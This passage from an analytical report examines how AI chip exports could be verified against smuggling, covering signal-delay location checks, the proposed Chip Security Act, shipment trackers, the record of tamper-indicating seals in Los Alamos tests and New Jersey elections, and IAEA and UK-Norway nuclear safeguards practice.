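| Signed reply from the chip | No reply | The real chip may be answering from another place |
| Unannounced visit with a power-on test | The server does not start | High labour cost; real servers can leave the next day |

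Switching on every machine would be slow, and a large AI server may need more power than a warehouse can supply. But an inspector looking for missing servers has a good chance of detecting the problem with a small random sample, unlike a laboratory looking for ten altered chips in 10,000. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If nearly all of them are dummies, checking one or two will probably be enough.

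A visit combined with a signed reply would be stronger than either alone. The inspector can see which machine she is connected to, and a short calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time would guard against a replica with a cheap computer inside. Of the three, I expect the visit would have done the most against the alleged scheme, because the dummy servers did not work.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

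Visits are too expensive to repeat every week, so much of the current interest is in checking a chip's location from a distance. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do it. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and data centres may block the real one. The paper favours the method CNAS also proposed, which times signals between the chip and trusted servers at known places, called "landmarks" in the paper.

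The method relies on the speed of light, which is about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The message had to travel out and back, so the one-way trip accounts for at most 5 milliseconds, and the chip is at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 km away. Light in glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the whole path is fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km. In general:

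maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal between them needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip at light speed, or 26 through fibre, so a chip that replies to Singapore in 10 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong or in the next building on a slow network. Timings from several landmarks narrow the area, because each timing sets a circle around its landmark and the chip must be inside all of the circles.

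A host can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Delay makes the chip look farther from the landmark than it is, which doesn't help someone who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Singapore. The guarantee is weaker for systems that estimate position from typical internet delays. IAPS warns that a private fibre line, which avoids the usual congestion and detours, can carry messages faster than such a system expects. Using the speed of light as the limit avoids this problem but gives a larger circle of possible locations.

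IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 km. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that argues for mandatory checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and describes this as enough to identify the country nearly every time. That seems right for Singapore, but less so for a data centre just outside China's border, where half the estimates could be off by more than the distance to the border. The checks would be cheap in any case, since IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

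### Servers in boxes do not answer

A chip has to be running and connected before it can reply. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that delay-based checks therefore reveal little during shipping and warehousing. This is a serious gap because Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. A landmark would have received no reply from a boxed server, whether it was in Company-1's warehouse or on the way to China. It would also receive no reply from the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

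The smuggler's customer can also keep a server off the internet after switching it on. An exporter would need a rule for chips that don't respond online, for example that the owner must show an inspector any chip that hasn't responded within 60 days of delivery. Such a rule would not have stopped the shipments of April and May 2025, because they allegedly took about three weeks. It might have flagged servers bought in 2024, before Company-1 could order so many more.

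Customs officers can find equipment while its chips are not communicating. In 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. The Associated Press (2026) reported that on 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 AI servers, declared as electric components, in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. Officials believe the shipment was connected to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which customs seized 72 servers.

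The October servers were worth about $12.2 million, or some $400,000 each. At that price, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought around 6,000 servers, which fits the allegation that hiding their absence took thousands of dummies. The two Malaysian seizures total 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each server held eight. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that estimate is roughly right, customs inspections like these catch a very small part of the trade.

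American authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers to build cases against suspected smugglers, according to TechRepublic, which cites an August 2025 Reuters report. Most of the trackers were reportedly in the packaging and some were inside the servers. A few were as large as smartphones.

A tracker has its own battery, so it can cover the journey that a signal-delay check misses. But if someone repacks the servers, as the logistics company allegedly did for Company-1, a tracker in the original box is left behind. A tracker hidden inside the server travels with it, but it is itself an implant, and a buyer who finds it has good reason to wonder what else is in the machine. Trackers therefore suit an investigation of a few suspects better than a permanent arrangement that buyers have to accept.

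### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of repeated check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The June 2026 text by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, allows four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
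- periodic assurances from an American-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark, using software or firmware;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The bill calls the assurances "attestations", but they are a company's word and involve no signature from a chip.

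The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different countries and buyers. The Commerce Department's choices would matter a lot, because the August 2025 audit of Company-1 was an inspection of stock at a buyer's site, and a buyer can know about a "periodic" audit weeks ahead. If officials accept audits that consist of reading labels, the law could require the check that the dummies were built to pass. The June text does allow officials, after a reasonable time for repairs, to demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. That could become the rule that signal-delay checks need for chips that don't respond.

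The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has replied that Nvidia's representatives told him tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review interview, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

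Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence than a remembered conversation. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, which TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes as a complement to the software.

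So locating chips seems feasible when the operator cooperates. It is less clear whether the tool would work against an operator who doesn't. It runs on servers that the host controls, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a timetable for the requirement or explained exactly how it will verify location during audits. The tool includes cryptographic attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper chips, such as the H100s and H200s named in the Supermicro indictment.

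The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects that location checks would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers that the text explicitly forbids back doors. The June wording is softer, saying only that the law does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. A brief signed reply need not expose a customer's data, but any software that answers outside messages needs maintenance and can contain mistakes, so the objection has some merit against a careless design.

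In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found signal delay to be the cheapest of the bill's main alternatives, as Infobae reports from MIT Technology Review. It was also judged the hardest to evade. Government spending would be small under any option. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the work to need ten more employees and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Those employees would write rules, process licences and prepare reports, so exporters or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking. Avellar suggests checking signal delays first and sending people when something looks wrong, which would reserve the expensive visits for cases the cheaper check can't resolve.

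Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, and this bill is the tracking measure among them. Senator Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, and Eastland reported that the three bills had changed little. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one in early December 2026. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* described a potential showdown with the president over the chip measures.

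If the bill becomes law, it will help officials find a diverted chip but won't stop the chip from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting.

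## How seals perform in tests and in daily use

A location check can show that a server is in the right building, but not whether somebody opened it on the way. Seals are meant to show that. In tests, practised attackers have defeated every design they studied, usually within minutes. In daily use, the people responsible for a seal often don't check it.

### What different seals record

*Anti-Evidence Seals*, a 2006 Los Alamos National Laboratory paper on some new designs, reports more than 5,000 seals on the market, most of them variations on a dozen or so ideas. Mechanical seals then cost 4 cents to $20, and electronic ones $25 to $2,000. The table groups seals by the evidence they leave. Its last column gives the number of each kind among the 94 designs that Johnston and Garcia tested at Los Alamos in the 1990s.

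| Family | Evidence that someone has opened it | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adhesive tape or label | Torn layers, or a warning word that appears on peeling | 28 |
| Plastic strap or padlock | A cut or strained closure | 13 |
| Wire loop, metal cable or metal ribbon | A cut or broken loop | 36 |
| Bolt | A cut steel pin | 10 |
| Passive fibre-optic | A changed pattern of light | 2 |
| Electronic | A stored or transmitted alarm | 3 |
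| Secure container | Damage to the container itself | 2 |

Adhesive seals are the easiest to fit to a server because they need only a clean seam, whereas a strap, cable or bolt needs a hole to pass through. But Appel (2011), in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, warns that a tape that works on cardboard may hold poorly on a steel cabinet. A cable's strands splay when cut, which makes the cut harder to hide, according to the seal maker NovaVision (2026). Steel bolts also delay a thief, but Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, calls any seal that doubles as a lock a compromise.

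A fibre-optic seal is a loop of fibre that carries light. To check a passive seal, the inspector shines a light through the loop and compares the pattern with an earlier photograph. An active seal sends light through the loop continuously and detects any interruption. Williams, Britt and Humble (2015), in *A tamper-indicating quantum seal*, consider conventional versions vulnerable to false signals, and built a laboratory version that uses pairs of entangled photons to detect them. In each 10-second sample, it had a better than 99.99 per cent chance of detecting a false signal and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm. A year contains about 3.2 million such samples, so 10,000 of these seals would raise about 32 false alarms a year. That rate would be excellent in a data centre, but it might not hold there, because the seal tolerates only changes of less than a millimetre in the light's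 path, and servers vibrate and warm up.

Electronic seals can record when someone opened them, and some send an alert. In May 2026, Tive began selling a single-use cable seal worldwide that works with a 5G tracker and reports a cut at once (Tive 2026). The alert helps if somebody is ready to respond. Tive's announcement mentions extensive testing but gives no results.

### The Los Alamos tests

The Los Alamos team began with mechanical and other unpowered seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 seals it examined, including some that nuclear programmes were using or considering. Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 designs in 1996.

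Because a defeat had to escape the seal's own inspection protocol, cutting a strap and leaving it on the floor did not count.

Testers demonstrated one to three attacks on each seal design, 132 in all, and every design failed. An attack took one well-practised person 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from 3 seconds to just over two hours. The tools, materials and services for an attack cost $56 on average and never more than $750, and one person could carry everything needed.

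More expensive seals took almost no longer to attack. The correlation between price and attack time was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squared, that means price accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attack time. Each extra dollar added about a second.

As the team added designs, its totals rose to 289 attacks on 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) and 393 attacks on 244 seals in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006). Counting only the fastest attack on each seal, the median time was 43 seconds and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. The earlier average of 4.3 minutes covered all 132 attacks, including slow ones, so the two figures do not show that seals got worse. The median time to think of a successful attack was 12 minutes, although learning to carry it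 out often took much longer. Price still predicted very little, with a correlation of 0.10.

The totals overlap because the same laboratory was extending its own work, so they are best read as one long research programme. Other laboratories would have to repeat the work to confirm the numbers independently.

### How far the results reach

Seals were usually recorded as "defeated" without an experiment involving inspectors. Only 7 per cent of the 393 attacks, about 28, went through rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Users examined attacked seals less formally for another 7 per cent. For 52 per cent, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team had no users to ask and relied on its own experience. Johnston argues that highly realistic testing is probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap. This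 is persuasive for an attack that takes ten seconds, but less so for one that takes two hours and requires a craftsman's skill.

Test conditions can make seals look weaker or stronger than they are in daily use. The published times for defeating seals leave out the attackers' practice, and the attackers studied some seals without the guards, fences and cameras that would normally surround them. But Johnston and Garcia report in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that managers often send their best inspectors to a test, where they are unusually alert. Ordinary inspectors might miss more in daily use.

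The data are now 20 to 30 years old, and only 3 of the 94 designs in the 1996 study were electronic. In the 2006 work, expensive electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, but current products have newer sensors and live connections.

Newer public evidence is patchy. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) describes five ways to hide the opening of one kind of tamper-evident election bag, even though the manufacturer prints the bag's number on the adhesive layer of its tape. In Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices*, the researcher Schwettmann describes most seal checks as cursory, which matches the Los Alamos team's experience but is not a measurement. One reason for the scarcity of data, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), is that manufacturers still try to protect their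 products by keeping the workings secret, so few details of the products or of attacks on them become public. An inspecting party that wanted to rely on a current electronic seal would have to commission tests of that product, preferably with its own inspectors taking part.

### Training inspectors and guarding the spares

The Los Alamos team's list of common myths, which DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reprinted, includes the belief that seals have no value because all of them can fail.

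Johnston and Garcia also graded each attack by how close an examination it could withstand:

1. the usual inspection;
2. an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal;
3. a careful look at the outside and the inside, after opening the seal;
4. the best available forensic techniques.

The researchers knew of no technique that would expose about 15 per cent of the 289 attacks on seals. Some kind of more thorough examination would have exposed the other 85 per cent, about 245 attacks, so much of the weakness lay in how people examined the seals.

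Johnston found that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 27 per cent had feasible but more difficult or expensive ones. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the particular seal they inspect, and to practise on seals that have been attacked. Seals also need protection before and after use. Someone with access to unused seals may steal one or plant a defect, and discarded seals can be used for parts. A locked store, regular counts and supervised disposal are inexpensive precautions.

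On the 1996 figures, spending an extra dollar on each of 10,000 seals would add about a second to the time an attack takes. Spending that $10,000 on training would probably do more good. Yet Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made even simple improvements. Security managers would anxiously ask whether a weakness had an easy fix, feel relieved to hear that it did, and then not apply it.

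Stricter inspection also leads to more false accusations, because inspectors who suspect every scratch will accuse honest hosts. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 servers, five of which intruders have opened. If the inspectors catch 80 per cent of the opened servers and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the rest, they will report about 104 servers, only four of which had been opened. These numbers are invented, but real programmes face the same trade-off. The inspecting party would need the right to re-inspect all 104 servers and enough staff to do it.

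### Seals that hold a secret

An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives. In the meantime, the intruder can try to hide the evidence or fit a fresh seal. Johnston's team proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which instead hold a secret from the day of installation and erase it when someone opens the container. The inspector later asks for the secret, and a wrong answer indicates entry.

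The team's "Time Trap" prototype is a small electronic device that goes inside the container. It works as follows:

1. The device picks a random key and displays it, and the installer writes it down.
2. After the container closes, the device uses the key to calculate a new two-letter code every minute.
3. When its light sensor detects an opening, the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute.
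4. The inspector opens the container and checks that the displayed time is the present one and that the code fits the recorded key.

An intruder who opens the container before the inspector does sees one code, which doesn't help predict later ones. Each code has two letters with 13 possible values each, so there are 169 codes, and a single guess has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being right. The parts cost $8. Headquarters can also withhold the key from the inspector, who then cannot invent a correct report without visiting the container. This addresses the faked checks that Johnston had found in other programmes.

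The Time Trap would be less convenient for a server that has to run for three years, because reading it means opening the lid. Another prototype answers by radio from inside a closed truck, speaking one of 135 company slogans, and only authorised people know which one to expect. As built, it allows three enquiries before someone has to reprogram it. A data-centre operator may not want an unfamiliar radio inside a server, and the batteries would have to last between visits. The key or slogan must also stay secret, so security depends partly on protecting the record of it.

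The inventors at Los Alamos National Laboratory rated the security of their own prototypes between medium and high. They had taken only four of their more than 20 designs beyond proof of principle, and they reported very little interest from Washington. The principle has done better in powered enclosures that erase cryptographic keys when someone breaks in.

### Six seal plans for New Jersey's voting machines

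A seal can fail without a skilled intruder, as happened in New Jersey. State law had required a numbered seal on each voting machine for decades, according to Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*. In 2008, the state was defending its paperless machines in court and relied mainly on seals to protect their firmware. Anyone who replaced the firmware could have falsified one election after another, and tests outside a real election might not have detected the replacement.

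The cover of the machine's main circuit board had a hole for a seal. Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who testified as an expert in the case, saw machines from two counties and found no seal in that hole. He guessed that technicians had removed any original seal while changing the batteries, which they did every year or two, and never replaced it.

A second seal blocked access to the cartridge that stored the votes. On election night the poll workers had to cut it, write its number on a form and send both in. They earned $200 for a 15-hour day and had two hours of training, none of it about inspecting seals. Appel checked 50 forms from the February 2008 primary and found a seal number on half of them. On the others the space was blank or held the number of the voting machine. That November he and other observers watched five precincts close, and in two of them the workers left the seals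 on the floor. The poll workers never had the list of correct numbers, so they couldn't have recognised a wrong one. No county clerk refused to certify a result because numbers were missing.

The state added seals after the judge asked what it would do. Appel and Johnston found ways to defeat them, and the state proposed replacements. By March 2009 the plan called for six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that he had never seen more than three on one system, even in nuclear safeguards, and that using so many would make each one less likely to get proper attention. In a demonstration, the state's own elections director spoiled nine adhesive seals in a row. The ones he finally applied had gaps that an inspector could have mistaken for signs of tampering.

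Appel showed the court that he could remove and restore an earlier set of seals, those used in the third plan, in under 45 minutes. Most of the seals looked unaltered to the judge's untrained eye. In February 2010 she ordered the state to write a protocol, train its inspectors and keep proper records of serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline, and in September it still had not chosen its seals.

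Appel testified for the side that wanted the machines removed. Michael Shamos, also a computer scientist, was the opposing expert, as he recalls in a letter printed with Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. But the evidence about routine failure is stronger than one expert's opinion of the hardware, because the half-empty forms were official records and the judge insisted on a protocol despite thinking the newer seals would improve security.

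Appel thinks seals can work when the container was designed for them, the period is short, intruders have limited access and the people in charge have reason to report problems. A server in a host's data centre meets none of these conditions well. Most servers were not designed for seals, and the host has years of access and may prefer not to report a broken one. Technicians also need to replace parts, as New Jersey's needed to replace batteries. At each visit, somebody must remove the old seal, fit a new one and update the record. If they forget to update it even once, the next inspector will have no record to compare with the new seal.

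In elections, candidates and voters need assurance as much as officials do, so Appel argues in Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) that witnesses from the parties and the public must be able to get training on the particular seals in use. He knew of no place that had tried this. The same problem would arise with AI hardware if several governments relied on one seal and only one of them knew how to check it.

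### Network equipment intercepted in transit

At about the same time, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was opening packages in transit, and even careful poll workers would have had trouble detecting the tampering. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an item from an internal NSA newsletter that became public on 13 May 2014, describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets. Staff took the shipments to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the devices and put them back in transit. The newsletter describes such operations as some of the most productive that the agency's hacking unit ran. In one case, an implant contacted the agency several months later and gave it access to the network.

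Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* quotes the journalist Glenn Greenwald as writing that the NSA repackaged devices "with a factory seal". The newsletter mentions repackaging but no factory seal, so it does not establish what the customer saw on the box. However, it shows that a state could open a shipment and send it on, and that at least one altered device went into service.

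Intact factory packaging is weak evidence that a state has not tampered with a shipment. Manufacturers design the packaging for millions of ordinary customers, and a state can buy the same product and study the tape. The buyer usually has no genuine sample for comparison and has not been told separately which seal number to expect. An inspecting party could use its own seals and send their numbers and close-up photographs by another route. This would make interception slower and riskier for the state, though the Los Alamos results give little reason to think it would be impossible.

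Cisco, the network-equipment maker, denied in its response to the disclosures, *Customer Recommendations*, that it worked with any government to weaken its products. Its security chief, John Stewart, said in March 2015 that Cisco had begun shipping equipment for its most sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, and The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) reports that it also used fake identities. This was meant to keep an agency from identifying a particular customer's parcel. According to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*, Stewart admitted that some risk would remain and that Cisco lost control of a box once a carrier had it.

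That precaution would be awkward for AI chips because export-control officers look for false names and addresses unconnected to the buyer as signs of diversion. Hiding the destination from a spy can therefore spoil the custody record that the exporter needs, unless the exporter and the government keep a confidential record of the real destination.

The buyer can also examine the equipment on arrival. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI systems, recommends inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing. Seals were meant to save the expense of this re-inspection. A buyer who fears tampering by a state could use seals to decide which boxes to examine first, but should still examine boxes whose seals are intact.

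### Classes of failure

Johnston counted at least 105 types of attack on seals and sorted most of them into ten categories. A shorter list is more useful for designing a programme for AI servers, and it has to include failures that happen without an attacker.

| Failure | What happens | Consequence | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Somebody enters by a route the seal does not cover | An altered server has an intact seal | Seal or inspect every opening, and examine the whole chassis |
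| Copying | A counterfeit bears the right number | The inspector accepts the wrong seal | Random features photographed at installation, or a secret that opening erases |
| Replacement | A genuine spare takes the original's place | The entry goes unnoticed if nobody compares numbers | Control of spares, and a list of numbers that the host cannot edit |
| Poor reading | The inspector misses a visible trace | The inspecting party relies on a machine that someone has opened | Practice on attacked samples, and fewer seals per machine |
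| Insider help | An installer or inspector cooperates with the intruder | The paperwork looks correct | Staff from two different parties, and codes the inspector cannot know in advance |
| Missing records | Nobody noted which seal went on which server | The inspector has nothing to compare | Refusing to accept a server until its entry is complete |
| False alarms | Wear, bad installation or deliberate damage looks like entry | Costly re-inspections, or staff who learn to ignore warnings | Durability tests, and an agreed procedure for re-inspection |

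## Seals on nuclear material and warheads

New Jersey's officials often had no record of which seal belonged on which voting machine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps such records for tens of thousands of seals on nuclear material and equipment. If one of its seals fails, inspectors can usually measure the material again. Verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads is harder, because governments must seal and track an object whose design inspectors are not allowed to see.

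### The life of a metal seal

The IAEA's traditional seal is a small copper and brass capsule that inspectors have used since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes its construction. It has a base and a cap, each with unique markings on the inside surface. One seal's life goes roughly like this:

1. Before the seal goes into use, the IAEA has a record of the markings inside it.
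2. At the plant, an inspector passes a multi-stranded wire around the item and through the base, then snaps the cap on. The markings are now out of sight.
3. On a later visit, an inspector examines the wire and the container for damage or tampering.
4. She cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one, with its wire, back to headquarters in Vienna.
5. Staff there compare the markings inside the old seal with the originals.

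To fit a counterfeit seal, an intruder has to reproduce markings that are hidden while the original is in place. Forcing the cap off to see them damages the seal, which cannot be reclosed. The arrangement also splits the work between the inspector, who examines the wire, and someone in Vienna, who examines the markings.

The drawback of checking seals in Vienna is delay. When an inspector cuts off a seal, they know only that its outside looked right. By the time staff in Vienna determine whether it was genuine, a new seal is already on the container. If the old seal was counterfeit, somebody may have disturbed the contents before the new one was attached. The old seal also needs its own custody record for the trip to Vienna.

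Inspectors can check other seals during the visit. The COBRA seal is a loop of fibre-optic cable with many separate cores. When an inspector closes it, the seal body cuts some of the cores at random, which gives the seal its fingerprint. As with other passive fibre-optic seals, inspectors check it by comparing photographs of the light pattern. The IAEA deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually alongside metal seals on the same item. It has introduced a newer passive seal that inspectors check on the spot with a handheld device.

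Electronic seals also keep a history. The IAEA's EOSS, an active fibre-optic seal, logs the time of every opening and closing. A plant operator can therefore open a container for legitimate work without an inspector present, and the inspector can later compare the log with the operator's explanation and with camera footage.

| Seal | What identifies it | When the inspecting party gets the answer | Main drawback |
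|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Markings inside the cap and base | After the seal returns to Vienna | Every full check uses up a seal |
| COBRA | Pattern of cut fibres | During the visit | Depends on two good photographs |
| Newer passive seal | Features that a handheld device reads | During the visit | The device also has to be trustworthy |
| Electronic | The seal's own electronics | When somebody reads the log | Needs power and more complicated equipment |

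Sandia National Laboratories is developing more seal designs. Smartt argues in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that seals need better tamper indication and identification because adversaries are getting more capable. The tests at Los Alamos give some support to this view, since the team defeated every passive seal it examined, including some that nuclear programmes used.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, 25,600 in 2022 and 26,000 in 2023. These seals were on nuclear material, important plant equipment or the IAEA's own instruments. In 2023 inspectors carried out 3,136 field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field, so they verified a little under two seals per field day, along with their other work. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

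### Pairing a seal with a camera

When nuclear material is hard to measure again, the IAEA prefers to have two devices, such as a seal and a camera, covering every plausible route for removing it. According to its safeguards glossary, the two should work independently, and no single failure or act of tampering should be able to defeat both. They can also be two seals of different types, which is one reason to put a COBRA seal and a metal seal on the same container.

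Suppose a seal and a camera each miss one intrusion in ten. If their failures are independent, an intruder gets past both once in a hundred attempts. But the figure may be close to one in ten again if one corrupt employee can swap the seal and switch off the lights in front of the camera. A second metal seal from the same batch would likewise add little, because somebody who had learned to defeat one could defeat the other.

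A camera also helps when an accident damages a seal. If a forklift snags the seal wire on a cask, the footage may show the collision and that nobody opened the lid. If a crane blocks the camera's view, the seal can still show whether anyone opened the cask. The IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras in 2023. It seals the cameras too, because an intruder might tamper with them instead of the seal on the cask.

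If one measure fails and the other holds, the earlier measurement may still be valid. If both fail, the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge, and inspectors have to measure the material again to establish how much is there. They can count items, weigh containers, measure radiation with portable detectors or send samples to a laboratory. In 2022, the IAEA used 1,240 measuring systems that leave the material intact and collected 604 samples of nuclear material.

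Re-measurement can be expensive. Spent reactor fuel often goes into heavy storage casks with welded or bolted lids, and counting the fuel assemblies inside may mean moving the cask back to a shielded facility and opening it. A second seal or a camera costs much less, even over twenty years, than moving and opening the cask once.

Inspectors also need access. The director general of the IAEA (2025) said in September 2025 that military attacks on Iranian nuclear installations that June had brought inspections there to a complete stop. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks, but the IAEA was still trying to restore full inspections. No seal design helps while inspectors are kept out. An electronic log may cover the gap if the seal survives and inspectors eventually reach it. Otherwise, they have to measure whatever they find.

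### A pretend bomb in Norway

An IAEA inspector can usually measure the material she seals, but an inspector watching a state dismantle a warhead can't measure it freely, because detailed measurements would reveal how the weapon works. Secrecy laws protect that information, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids states with nuclear weapons from helping other states to acquire them. Even a willing host therefore isn't allowed to show a foreign inspector the design.

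In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, started to work out what inspectors could do under that restriction. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a working paper for a conference on the treaty, describes their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing "Torland", a nuclear power giving up its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs, and Britons playing inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors had to follow one bomb from its arrival until its core was in a monitored store. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium.

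The inspectors and hosts worked through this sequence over several days:

1. The inspectors swept the dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors to look for hidden radioactive material, then applied seals inside it.
2. The hosts presented the bomb in a container, and an instrument confirmed that the radiation from it matched Torland's declaration.
3. Torland's staff took the bomb apart in stages. At agreed points they presented the core in a new sealed container, and the instrument checked it again.
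4. The inspectors measured every other container with ordinary detectors and let it leave only if they found no radioactive material in it.
5. Each night the core went into a secured temporary store.
6. At the end the core went to the monitored store, and the inspectors swept the dismantlement area again.

Sweeping the area mattered as much as sealing the containers, because Torland could have used a spare cobalt source hidden behind a wall to make a container look genuine while moving the real core elsewhere. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* had concluded from an earlier exercise that the chain of custody needed both measurements and seals.

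The hosts controlled almost everything the inspectors did in the high-security area. They took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. They covered sensitive objects with shrouds. They also supplied the seals and detectors, and their staff applied the seals while the inspectors watched.

Torland supplied the seals, so it could have cheated by keeping duplicates. To guard against this, the inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive and put some on each seal shortly before use. They photographed the random pattern, later took a second photograph, and flicked between the two images on a screen so that any speck that had moved would appear to jump. This was the cheapest idea in the exercise and one of the most effective. The hosts could check that the glitter contained no microphone, but they could not easily reproduce the pattern.

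### What went wrong in 2009

Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls within days. Others were in places where the inspectors struggled to photograph the glitter. Applying and checking so many seals took a lot of time, and the inspectors never managed to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. The UK-Norway Initiative thought the seals might be adequate for a short period but wanted new ideas for longer periods, because a host with the resources of a state would have time to find a weakness.

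The hosts did not have enough staff to both escort the inspectors and help with the technical work. At times the inspectors outnumbered them, and some inspectors could have taken measurements without supervision. The hosts also needed shrouded tools for the dismantling. Nobody could seal those tools, and a shroud could have hidden a shielded container.

More basically, the inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, which the paper calls the "initialisation problem". The serial numbers, documents and radiation reading all fitted Torland's account, but a fake with the right radioactive source could have fitted it too. The inspectors would then have maintained an unbroken chain of custody over a fake from there to the store.

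The inspectors nevertheless reported a high degree of confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exercise skipped authentication of the host-supplied equipment and assumed cameras were present without installing a full system. The paper also mentions several moments when Torland might have diverted material. It suggests that a host might not dare to exploit openings it could not predict, which is reasonable for a single dismantling over a few days but weaker for a host that can watch inspectors' habits for years. The inspectors' confidence also doesn't measure how often they would have caught cheating.

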